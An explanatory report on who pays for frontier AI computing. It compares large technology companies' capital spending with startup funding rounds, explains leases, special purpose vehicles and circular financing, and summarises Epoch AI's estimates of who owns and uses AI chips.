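# Who pays for frontier AI computing: large technology companies' capital spending and startup funding rounds

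## How computing capacity for AI is paid for

Companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train advanced AI models, and more chips to run the models for users. The industry calls this computing capacity compute. The chips sit in data centres, and a single large data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars to build and fill. A startup that develops AI models can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors in one funding round, and a large technology company can announce capital spending of hundreds of billions for one year. Usually the technology company buys the chips and the startup rents them, sometimes with money that the technology company has invested in it.

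### Four roles

Paying for chips involves four roles that news reports often don't distinguish: supplying the money, owning the chips, using them, and bearing the loss if demand falls short. The money can come from a company's profits, from investors who buy shares, or from lenders. Weak demand leads to losses because chips age quickly and an idle data centre earns nothing. A company that buys chips out of its profits and trains its own models on them fills all four roles.

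Most startups that develop frontier models (the most capable models of the day) use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how the world's AI chips are divided among companies, finds that this is true of most frontier developers. Most AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and, on some lists, Oracle. All of these except Meta are also big cloud companies, which rent computing capacity to others. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the data centre as the cloud company's product and probably the model developer's largest input cost. The cloud company therefore records the data centre as an asset, while the developer records its use as a running expense.

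Who bears the loss when a startup stops paying for computing capacity depends on the contract, but the cloud company still has the chips. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, describes documents in which one cloud company saw limited downside in building for its AI partner because it could resell the capacity or use it internally. Resale requires demand from other customers, however, and in a slump that hit every developer at once, the cloud company would be looking for new customers at the same time as all its rivals.

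A company can take on financial risk before it owns or uses anything. The Information, a technology news site, describes agreements in which a prospective tenant, before signing a full lease, tells a data-centre builder to start buying equipment and promises to reimburse the cost if the lease falls through. Lenders treat that promise as protection for their loan to the builder.

### Capital spending, leases and free cash flow

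Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. The company pays for these assets upfront but deducts their cost from its profit gradually over their useful life, which is called depreciation. If it buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it deducts $2 billion from its profit in each of those years. A company can therefore report high profits while its cash runs down.

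A company can also lease chips instead of buying them. A finance lease is a rental that runs for so much of the asset's life, or covers so much of its price, that accountants treat it as a purchase on credit. The company records the asset and a matching liability on its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. An operating lease is an ordinary rental, and the company records the rent as a running cost.

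Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending. It measures roughly how much money a company has left after paying for expansion. If it turns negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. US accounting rules do not define free cash flow, and companies calculate it in different ways. *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (National Law Review, 2026) covered 205 companies in the S&P 500. More than half of the measures they published made a single adjustment to operating cash flow, in most cases for capital spending. But some companies count lease items as capital spending and others leave them out, which matters for data centres. Under US rules, operating cash flow excludes repayments of principal on a finance lease, so a company that leases its chips this way can report higher free cash flow than a rival that paid cash for the same machines.

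### Funding rounds

A private company raises money in funding rounds, which are sales of new shares to chosen investors. The company and its investors agree on a valuation, which determines how large a share of the company the new money buys. A pre-money valuation excludes the new money, while a post-money valuation includes it. In an example from the glossary of the SEC (2024), the US markets regulator, an investor offers $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million. If the $1 million is pre-money, the company is worth $1.25 million after the deal and the investor holds 20%. If it is post-money, the investor holds 25%. In both cases the deal adds $250,000, not $1 million, to what the company can spend on chips.

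Companies tend to announce a funding round as one sum even when some of the money comes later. Committed capital is the money investors have promised, and a tranche is one instalment of it, which they release on a set date or once the company meets a condition. A startup that announces a $10 billion round may have $3 billion in the bank and a promise of $7 billion more if it hits a sales target.

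Some investors in AI startups are strategic investors, meaning companies that also sell to, buy from or compete with the startup. Published totals of venture funding include their money. GamesBeat's *U.S. Q4 VC investment results should renew optimism for 2026* notes that many corporate venture arms drew on their parent companies' capital to join large AI rounds in 2025. A rising total can therefore reflect large companies' cash as much as the enthusiasm of professional startup investors.

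### Compute commitments and special purpose vehicles

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent computing capacity in future years, though the term is often used for weaker arrangements. The contract may bind the customer in full, in part, or only above a minimum. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sorts the industry's best-known financing figures into signed or filed items, announced agreements, letters of intent, and analysts' sums of all of these. These categories carry very different legal and economic weight. Even a binding data-centre lease can be hard to see in a company's accounts, because companies do not record it as a liability until the service starts. David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at the rating agency Moody's, told Fortune (2026) that such obligations are "yet to be on the balance sheet" rather than missing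 from it.

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate company that exists to own one asset and borrow against it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes the usual arrangement in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Sponsors put in some equity, the SPV borrows the rest from private credit funds and other institutions, and the technology company holds a minority stake and signs a long lease. The SPV uses the rent to make its debt payments. *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, by White & Case, a law firm that works on such deals, describes a further layer. The technology company and a private credit firm jointly own a holding company, which owns all of the SPV. The technology company pays rent over many years instead of making one large purchase, and keeps most of the debt off its own balance sheet. The BIS economists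 call this "shadow borrowing".

### One cluster, four ways to pay

A hypothetical cluster, meaning a set of linked chips with its building and power equipment, costs $10 billion, excluding interest, electricity and the landlord's profit. That cost might appear in three published totals: large technology companies' capital spending, venture funding, and borrowing for data centres.

| Who buys the cluster | Capital-spending total | Venture total | Debt total | Sum of the three |
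|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technology company, with its own cash | $10bn | 0 | 0 | $10bn |
| An SPV, which borrows $8bn and leases the cluster out | 0 | 0 | $8bn | $8bn |
| A startup, which sells $10bn of shares | 0 | $10bn | 0 | $10bn |
| A cloud company, which also invests $10bn in the startup that rents the cluster | $10bn | $10bn | 0 | $20bn |

When the technology company pays cash for the chips, it both owns and uses them. Its free cash flow falls by $10 billion that year. If the cluster proves useless, the company's shareholders bear the loss. The purchase appears in only one of the three totals, capital spending.

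With the SPV, sponsors put in $2 billion of equity, a small part of it from the technology company, and lenders put in $8 billion. The technology company rents the cluster, and its capital spending does not rise. The $2 billion of equity falls outside all three totals, so their sum includes only $8 billion of the cluster's cost, or none of it if the debt total covers only bonds that technology companies issue in their own names. But if accountants class the rental as a finance lease and the technology company counts such leases as capital spending, the sum includes $10 billion for the lease as well as the SPV's $8 billion of debt, for a total of $18 billion.

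It is also harder to tell who would bear a loss. Fortune (2026), reporting on the BIS's annual report in June, describes long data-centre leases with exit clauses. Suppose the tenant uses such a clause after paying $5 billion in rent, and the SPV then sells the ageing cluster for $2 billion. The SPV has taken in $7 billion against $8 billion of debt, so the equity investors lose everything and the lenders are at least $1 billion short. If the technology company guaranteed the debt, it has to cover the shortfall, even though the obligation was never counted among its debts.

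A startup that sells $10 billion of shares and buys the cluster itself is both owner and user, and its old and new shareholders bear any loss. The purchase is capital spending, but it is left out of the capital-spending total because that total normally covers only a handful of listed technology companies. An analyst who added the startup to that total while also counting funding rounds would count the same $10 billion twice, once when the startup raised it and again when it bought the chips.

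The cloud company pays $10 billion to the firms that supply the chips and put up the building, and another $10 billion to the startup for new shares. The startup uses that investment to rent the cluster for $2 billion a year over five years, as it has promised. After five years, the cloud company has paid out $20 billion and received $10 billion back, leaving it down $10 billion, the price of one cluster. It also holds the startup's shares and some worn chips. Yet the capital-spending and venture totals have each gone up by $10 billion. The rent contract may also be reported as a $10 billion compute commitment, and a reader could mistakenly add the three figures and get $30 billion.

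Each entry is correct, but adding them counts the cluster twice, and this would happen even if the cloud company had not invested in its own customer. If pension funds had bought the startup's shares instead, the cloud company would still have bought a $10 billion cluster and the startup would still have raised $10 billion to rent it, so the sum would still be $20 billion. The pension funds' money would then have repaid the cloud company for its cluster, whereas in the original case the cloud company's own money came back to it as rent.

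### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends all or much of the money with that supplier. This is common in AI deals. The FTC staff examined three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers and found terms that required the developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud. One cloud company had said publicly that its investments and cloud contracts were separate. But internal documents, which few outsiders ever see, suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. The evidence runs only to September 2024.

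*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count of circular relationships, in which one firm invests in another and the two also trade as supplier and customer. Among 1,246 AI firms between 2021 and 2025, pairs with such relationships accounted for 16.1% of investment deals between AI firms and 46.4% of the value of those deals. The investor was the supplier in 64% of the circular relationships. In the rest, the customer invested in its supplier or the two firms sold to each other.

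The share of money that returns to the investor must be lower than 46.4%, but the deal data are not detailed enough to calculate how much lower. They give the value of a whole round without splitting it among the investors, so a $10 billion round in which a chip supplier bought $500 million of shares counts as $10 billion of circular investment. The definition also does not require the investment and the purchase to be part of the same deal.

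In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, Smith (2025), who writes about economics, thinks the deals are closer to vendor finance than to round-tripping. In round-tripping, firms pass money back and forth to create the appearance of sales. In vendor finance, a seller lends a customer the money to buy something the customer really wants, as General Motors does with cars. Smith's reasons are that the payments for chips run one way and that the developer needs the chips for its main business. Frost and colleagues add that a supplier may be a good financier because it can observe how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, which a bank cannot easily do.

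The comparison with car loans is imperfect because a car buyer repays the loan out of wages, while a startup that spends more than it earns pays its suppliers partly out of its next funding round. The suppliers' sales therefore depend on investors' willingness to keep funding the startup as well as on customer demand. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) describe what happens if investors lose that willingness. Trouble at a company that has received investment from its suppliers lowers both their expected revenue and the value of their stakes in it, which weakens the debt in the deals. The cloud company in the example would lose its tenant and its investment together. They cite a review of 14 circular transactions since 2023, which together involved about $300 billion of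 equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Adding these three figures would count many dollars twice, because the equity and debt help to pay for the commitments.

Jan Frederik Slijkerman, who covers technology for the bank ING, told the German broadcaster DW that he saw no systemic risk to the industry in these ties because the largest companies involved are so strong financially. He is probably right about companies that buy clusters with spare cash, since they can write off a bad investment and carry on. His argument applies less to lenders who rely on the rent paid to an SPV. They may not know how exposed they are, and two lenders could each be counting on seizing the same chips. Fortune reported that the BIS warned in its annual report that companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly, "with risks of the same asset being pledged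 multiple times".

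## Capital spending by large technology companies compared with startup funding, 2023 to 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest owners of data centres, spent over $515 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026. Startups around the world seem to have raised more over the same months, about $700 billion going by the headline sums. But from 2023 to 2025, AI startups, the ones most likely to need AI chips, raised only about half as much each year as the four companies spent.

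### The two totals by year

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tallies the four companies' capital spending each quarter. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of their total for 2024, which implies they spent about $250 billion in 2024. The companies' own results add up to about $150 billion for 2023 and $410 billion for 2025.

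The worldwide venture totals in the table come from CB Insights, which sells data on private companies. Its *State of Venture* (2026) covers the years to 2025. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the CB Insights count of $698.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The longest consistent series for AI covers only the United States and comes from PitchBook, a rival data company. *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) gives the yearly figures. The NVCA, the trade association of US venture firms, puts AI at 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that US startups raised through September.

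| | Capital spending, four companies | Venture funding worldwide (CB Insights) | AI startups, US only (PitchBook) | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $150bn | $290bn | $71bn | under $37bn over 2023 and 2024 |
| 2024 | about $250bn | $320bn | $116bn | under $37bn over 2023 and 2024 |
| 2025 | about $410bn | $469bn | $209bn | at least $53bn |
| January–September 2026 | over $515bn | $698bn | about $427bn | $227bn |

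OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two largest startups that develop frontier models. The 2026 figure for the pair comes from CB Insights, and the earlier ones come mainly from PitchBook. According to PitchBook, the two had raised a combined $306 billion by the middle of 2026. Crunchbase, a third data company, counted $217 billion for them in the first half of that year (Riley 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). PitchBook also recorded a $40 billion round for OpenAI and a $13 billion round for Anthropic in 2025. Subtracting these three amounts from the $306 billion leaves about $36 billion for all years through 2024 combined.

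A like-for-like comparison resolves part of the puzzle. Total venture funding was also almost twice the four companies' capital spending in 2023, because most of it went to startups that didn't need large computing clusters. The total still includes many such deals. For example, one of the largest European deals that CB Insights counted as startup funding in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

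AI startups are the fairer comparison, and their funding came much closer to the four companies' capital spending in 2026. US AI startups raised a little under half of what the four companies spent in 2023 and 2024, about half in 2025, and more than four-fifths in the first nine months of 2026. The gap is smaller still when the rest of the world is included, as CB Insights puts AI funding worldwide at $495.5 billion for those nine months. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the change. Without them, AI startups worldwide raised about $268 billion, roughly half of the four companies' capital spending. That is close to the ratio in earlier years, even though the earlier figures include both companies.

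The near-tie also depends on the first quarter, when AI startups raised far more than the four companies spent. By the third quarter, they raised less than half as much as the companies spent. AI startups raised $237.6 billion in the first quarter and $149.5 billion in the second, according to CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026), and $103.3 billion in the third, according to Kommersant. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the four companies spent roughly $133 billion, $172 billion and $210 billion in those quarters. For their full-year total to match the low end of the companies' own spending forecast, AI startups would have to raise about $225 billion in the fourth quarter, more than twice what they raised in the third.

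The two columns also cover different points in time. A company's capital spending is mostly for equipment it has already bought or started to lease, while a funding round provides or promises a startup money for several years of expenses, including salaries and chip rental. The $227 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to what they paid for compute in 2026.

### Guidance for 2026 and 2027

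Listed companies tell investors roughly how much they plan to spend, in forecasts called guidance. All four companies' guidance rose during 2026, although their combined total fell slightly in October.

| | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 | Spent in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn | about $45bn |
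| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn | over $210bn |

To reach the October range, the four companies would have to spend roughly $205–225 billion in the final quarter. Alphabet alone would have to spend $63–73 billion, and Fitzgerald expects its spending that quarter to be unusually high. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, so the cut reflects slow supply more than any reduced willingness to spend.

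In the guidance that Fitzgerald collects, no company has given a figure for 2027 yet. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion, 35–39% more than the 2026 guidance, is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. This is plausible because third-quarter spending was already running at an annual rate of $840 billion, but it is one analyst's extrapolation and the companies have not committed to it.

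### What capital spending includes besides AI

None of the four companies publishes a capital-spending figure for AI alone. The overlap with other spending is clearest at Amazon, which also runs a retail business. Of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion (about 65%) went to its cloud division, AWS. The remaining $27.6 billion includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Even if none of that remainder went to AI, excluding it would lower the four companies' total for the quarter by only about 13%.

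AI is harder to separate from ordinary computing inside the data centres. AWS rents out storage, databases and general-purpose servers as well as AI chips. Amazon told investors that customers who spend more on AI also use more of these older services, so some of the growth in ordinary capacity is a result of AI. Alphabet says nearly all of its capital spending goes on technical infrastructure, but its data centres also run search, YouTube and its cloud business.

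The assets that large technology companies buy and the computing that startups rent also differ in how long they last. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A data centre may therefore house several generations of chips, whereas a startup that rents chips can use them only until its contract ends.

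Finance leases, which count as purchases on credit, cause a further problem, because the four companies report them differently. Suppose each company leased a $10 billion cluster for five years on such terms:

- Microsoft includes assets that it acquires under finance leases in its headline figure, so it would report the full $10 billion when the lease began.
- Meta adds its repayments of lease principal, and would report about $2 billion a year.
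- Alphabet reports its cash purchases of property and equipment, and the lease would add nothing.
- Amazon's forecast of $220 billion is for cash spending, so the lease would add nothing there either.

Fitzgerald adds finance leases to Amazon's quarterly figures. That makes Amazon easier to compare with Microsoft, but his $515 billion for the year to date and the $720–740 billion forecast are no longer calculated in quite the same way. Amazon could spend exactly as much cash as it planned and still finish above $220 billion on his count. Microsoft's method probably explains why late deliveries from other companies reduced its forecast, since it counts a lease only once the lease starts.

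### How the data providers count funding

Data providers disagree about how much startups raised, and the gap between their figures widened as funding rounds grew. The $508 billion in the table below is the sum of the four 2025 quarters in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), which uses PitchBook's data. CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026) gives one of the three differing figures for the first quarter of 2026.

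| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | $469bn | $286bn | $698bn |
| Crunchbase | $440bn | $305bn | about $669bn |
| PitchBook, as published by KPMG | $508bn | $333bn | about $731bn |

The nine-month Crunchbase total includes $159 billion for the third quarter, from International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), and the PitchBook total includes KPMG's third-quarter figure of $170.9 billion. Both totals are approximate because the providers revise earlier quarters. The puzzle remains whichever provider is used, since even the lowest total is about $150 billion more than the four companies' capital spending.

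CB Insights counts only equity, meaning sales of shares. PitchBook leaves out standalone loans but includes deals that mix shares and debt, which may explain part of its higher totals. KPMG's version also leaves out most rounds where a private equity firm was the only investor.

Rounds paid in instalments cause larger differences between providers' quarterly totals. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in early 2025 and received the money in stages. *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025), an analysis for PitchBook, counts the round as a single deal that had closed by September. CB Insights counts the payments separately: its *32 decacorn deals* (2025) lists $8.3 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2025, and its annual report dates another $22.5 billion, from the Japanese investor SoftBank, to late October. More than half of the round therefore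 falls into different quarters depending on the provider.

However, CB Insights sometimes counts money before it is invested. It recorded a $15 billion round for Anthropic in November 2025, when Microsoft had promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In 2026 all three providers included OpenAI's $122 billion round at its full announced value. Crunchbase's $217 billion total for the first half of 2026 consists of that round and Anthropic's rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion.

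Stanford and colleagues warn that many of the largest rounds are split into tranches or include money that investors had already promised. They cite Anthropic's $65 billion round, which included $15 billion committed earlier. If a data provider had already counted such a commitment when investors made it, the same dollars would appear in two rounds.

PitchBook counts share purchases by technology companies the same way it counts those by venture funds. In KPMG's data, rounds with at least one corporate investor made up $424 billion of the $560 billion that startups raised in the first half of 2026, or 76%, compared with 57% in 2025. These percentages overstate how much of the money came from corporate investors because they include whole rounds, as do Frost and colleagues' figures for circular deals. Stanford writes that much of the money in the four largest US deals of 2025 came from big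 technology companies.

PitchBook's definition of venture funding requires money from an outside source, so what Alphabet spends on its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, does not appear in venture totals. When an Alphabet subsidiary also sells shares to outsiders, the totals include the whole round, even any money from Alphabet itself. PitchBook credits Waymo, the self-driving-car company that Alphabet controls, with $27.1 billion of venture funding, and KPMG lists a $2.1 billion round in 2026 for Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company. Venture totals leave out the $85.7 billion that SpaceX raised when it listed its shares in June 2026, a few months after buying the AI developer xAI, because the providers treat a stock-market listing as the point at which early investors can sell.

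The AI label is also applied loosely. PitchBook applies it to Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, and to Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. PitchBook estimated that AI companies took 53% of venture money worldwide in 2025 (quoted in MUFG's *The AI Weekly*, 2026), while CB Insights put the share at 48%. For the third quarter of 2026, however, Crunchbase and CB Insights reported almost the same amount for AI, $102 billion and $103 billion. Their totals for all startups differ by $28 billion, so nearly all of that gap comes from companies outside AI.

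### Larger rounds and fewer deals

Rounds of $100 million or more (mega-rounds) account for all of the growth in venture funding since 2023. According to CB Insights, they raised $125 billion in 2023, $166 billion in 2024 and $307 billion in 2025, and their share of total funding rose from 43% to 65%. In the third quarter of 2026 their share was about 80%, from 299 deals. Smaller rounds totaled $165 billion in 2023, $153 billion in 2024 and $162 billion in 2025. They raised $38 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $152 billion.

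US funding is also concentrated in mega-rounds. Stanford and colleagues find that these rounds took 87.5% of the money in the first half of 2026, up from 56% in 2024. Smaller rounds raised $51.4 billion in those six months, almost exactly half of what they raised in all of 2025. Funding is highly concentrated even among the mega-rounds. According to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), half of the money in 2025 went to 0.05% of deals, which would be about eight deals. In the first quarter of 2026, five companies took $195.6 billion, nearly three-quarters of the US total, according to PitchBook-NVCA data. Worldwide, the average deal more than doubled, from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million in the first nine months of 2026, while the median rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million.

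The number of deals may still be falling, but this is less certain than most coverage suggests. CB Insights counted about 52,000 deals in 2022 and 35,400 in 2024, and those counts are old enough to have settled. It counted almost 23,500 for January to September 2026, down 18.1% from a year earlier, but that count may not have settled yet. *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary on the second-quarter data by the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that the deal count was the lowest in more than a decade.

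CB Insights counted 23,500 startup deals in the first nine months of 2026, 18.1% fewer than in the same months of 2025, but small deals often come to light months after they close. In January 2026 it had found 22,995 deals for the first nine months of 2025, and the 18.1% fall implies that it had raised that count to about 28,700 by October. The 2026 count will probably rise too, and if it does, much of the reported fall will vanish. PitchBook, which adds an estimate for deals it has not yet found, shows US deals increasing, with 16,348 in all of 2025 and about 14,700 in the first nine months of 2026.

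The largest rounds don't seem to have taken money away from other startups. Stanford argued in December 2025 that they probably hadn't, because so much of the money came from technology companies with their own reasons to spend on AI. The total for smaller rounds stayed steady, which fits that view, but smaller startups might have raised more if venture funds had put less into OpenAI and Anthropic.

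## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

Epoch AI has estimated who ends up with the chips, which capital spending and startup funding don't show directly. *AI Chip Owners* estimates how much computing power each large company had bought by the end of 2025, and *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much five frontier developers had available on that date. By then, five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of the compute in operation and owned almost none of it.

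### How the ownership estimates work

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing chip makers' reported revenue by the average price of each type of chip. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The conversion compares how many 8-bit calculations each chip can perform per second at its peak. Google's seventh-generation TPU, a chip that Google designs for itself, can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

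Dividing the chips among buyers is harder. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power and does not disclose each customer's share, but it has told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller proportion of Meta's capital spending during a year of heavy AI investment. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also accounts for hyperscalers paying 5–10% less than smaller cloud companies, which gets them about 3–6% more chips for their money than they would get at the average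 price.

Ownership is simpler to estimate for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips because, through 2025, each company kept the chips it designed. For xAI and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, the estimates come mostly from the capacity of their data centres. Epoch AI then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a range that contains 90% of the results.

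| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Microsoft | roughly 3 million | |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Amazon | roughly 2 million | |
| Oracle | roughly 1 million | |
| Chinese companies (official purchases) | about 1 million | |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 0.81–0.87 million |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | |

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rough estimates calculated from Epoch AI's inputs. Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Amazon for about 9% and Oracle for 7–8%. Applying those shares to the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold, and adding chips from AMD (Nvidia's main rival) and Amazon's own Trainium, gives a little over 6 million. But the three companies, Google and Meta together own 71% of the world total of 20 million. Subtracting Google's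 and Meta's holdings leaves about 6.9 million, so at least one of the three probably owns more than the table shows.

Google's lead comes from its TPUs, which make up about three-quarters of its computing power. Chinese companies' official purchases come to just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that 0.3–1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China over 2024 and 2025, so China may have received more Nvidia computing power through smuggling than through official sales.

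These estimates can change a lot with better information. In March 2026, Amazon's disclosures led Epoch AI to cut its count of second-generation Trainium chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Each chip counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so the revision removed over 0.7 million H100e, more than xAI owned. Epoch AI also notes that chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and software, so two fleets of equal size in H100e may not be equally useful.

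### Why the hyperscalers' share varies between estimates

The 71% figure is the combined share of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies had 63% in the first quarter of 2024. In an earlier version of this finding, Epoch AI estimated their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%.

A data error probably explains the difference. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice by failing to subtract them from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. The five companies' 14.2 million H100e is 68% of a 21 million total and 71% of a 20 million total.

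The five companies' share of Nvidia's chips alone, excluding TPUs and Trainium, is around 60%. Leaving out Oracle, as some lists do, would lower the 71% by about five points.

The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's sales to its other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers. But TPU production could increase the hyperscalers' share. Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google and supplies them, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than half the computing power of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025, although Anthropic has ordered some of the 2026 output for itself.

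### What five frontier developers use

The estimates below come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, which counts computing capacity as used if a developer has it available for research, training or running its models, even if some of it is idle. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI research division, and xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
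|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI's parent, SpaceX |
| Total | 6.13 million | | |

OpenAI's figure has the best support of the four largest. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and calculates how many chips that power would run. A second method divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing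 in 2025 by rental prices. It gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, very close to the first method's result.

The figure for Anthropic depends on an estimate by its competitor OpenAI, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in a memo to investors. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this capacity ran Trainium chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips, and estimates about 865 H100 equivalents per megawatt. The memo implies that Anthropic had about 74% as much power as OpenAI, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI widened its range in case the memo is wrong.

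Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's share of computing power by starting with all the chips Google owns. About 69% of them, or 3.42 million H100e, were probably running at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mainly by serving businesses, and 57% of the other half, which gives DeepMind 46% of the running chips. Epoch AI also guesses that Meta splits its chips about evenly between its AI lab and its older businesses, and calls the basis for that split "pretty rough". The ranges for both labs are so wide that DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

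The companies that own chips also rent them from others. Meta has signed cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies to supply its own customers. Even Google, the largest owner, agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

### The effect of installation delays

The five developers' 6.13 million H100e is 31% of the 20 million that chip makers had sold. But chips can't be used until they are delivered and installed. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it had cut this to a few weeks.

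| Delay between sale and operation | H100e running | All five developers | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 36% | 18% | 15% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 38% | 22% | 18% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | about 47% | 30% | 24% |

A longer delay before purchased chips start running would shrink the world total but barely change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, which Epoch AI bases on power that was already running. It would lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab, which Epoch AI bases on chips their parent companies had bought, because fewer of those chips would have been running. With those two estimates lowered, the combined share is about 47% of a world total of 12 million, compared with 51% if the 6.13 million were left unchanged. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's running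 AI compute in every case.

These shares exclude chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips might increase OpenAI's total by up to 25%, or about three percentage points of the world's running compute, assuming a one-quarter delay.

### What the other chips do

Assuming a one-quarter delay, about 10 million H100e were running outside the five developers. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of their uses but has enough evidence to identify some large ones.

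Meta and Google use large AI models to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Meta credits its recommendation models with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend watching Instagram videos. Under Epoch AI's median assumptions, Meta's older businesses used about 0.8 million H100e, mostly for recommendations. Google used about 0.7 million internally outside DeepMind, including for search, maps and translation. Chinese companies owned roughly another million.

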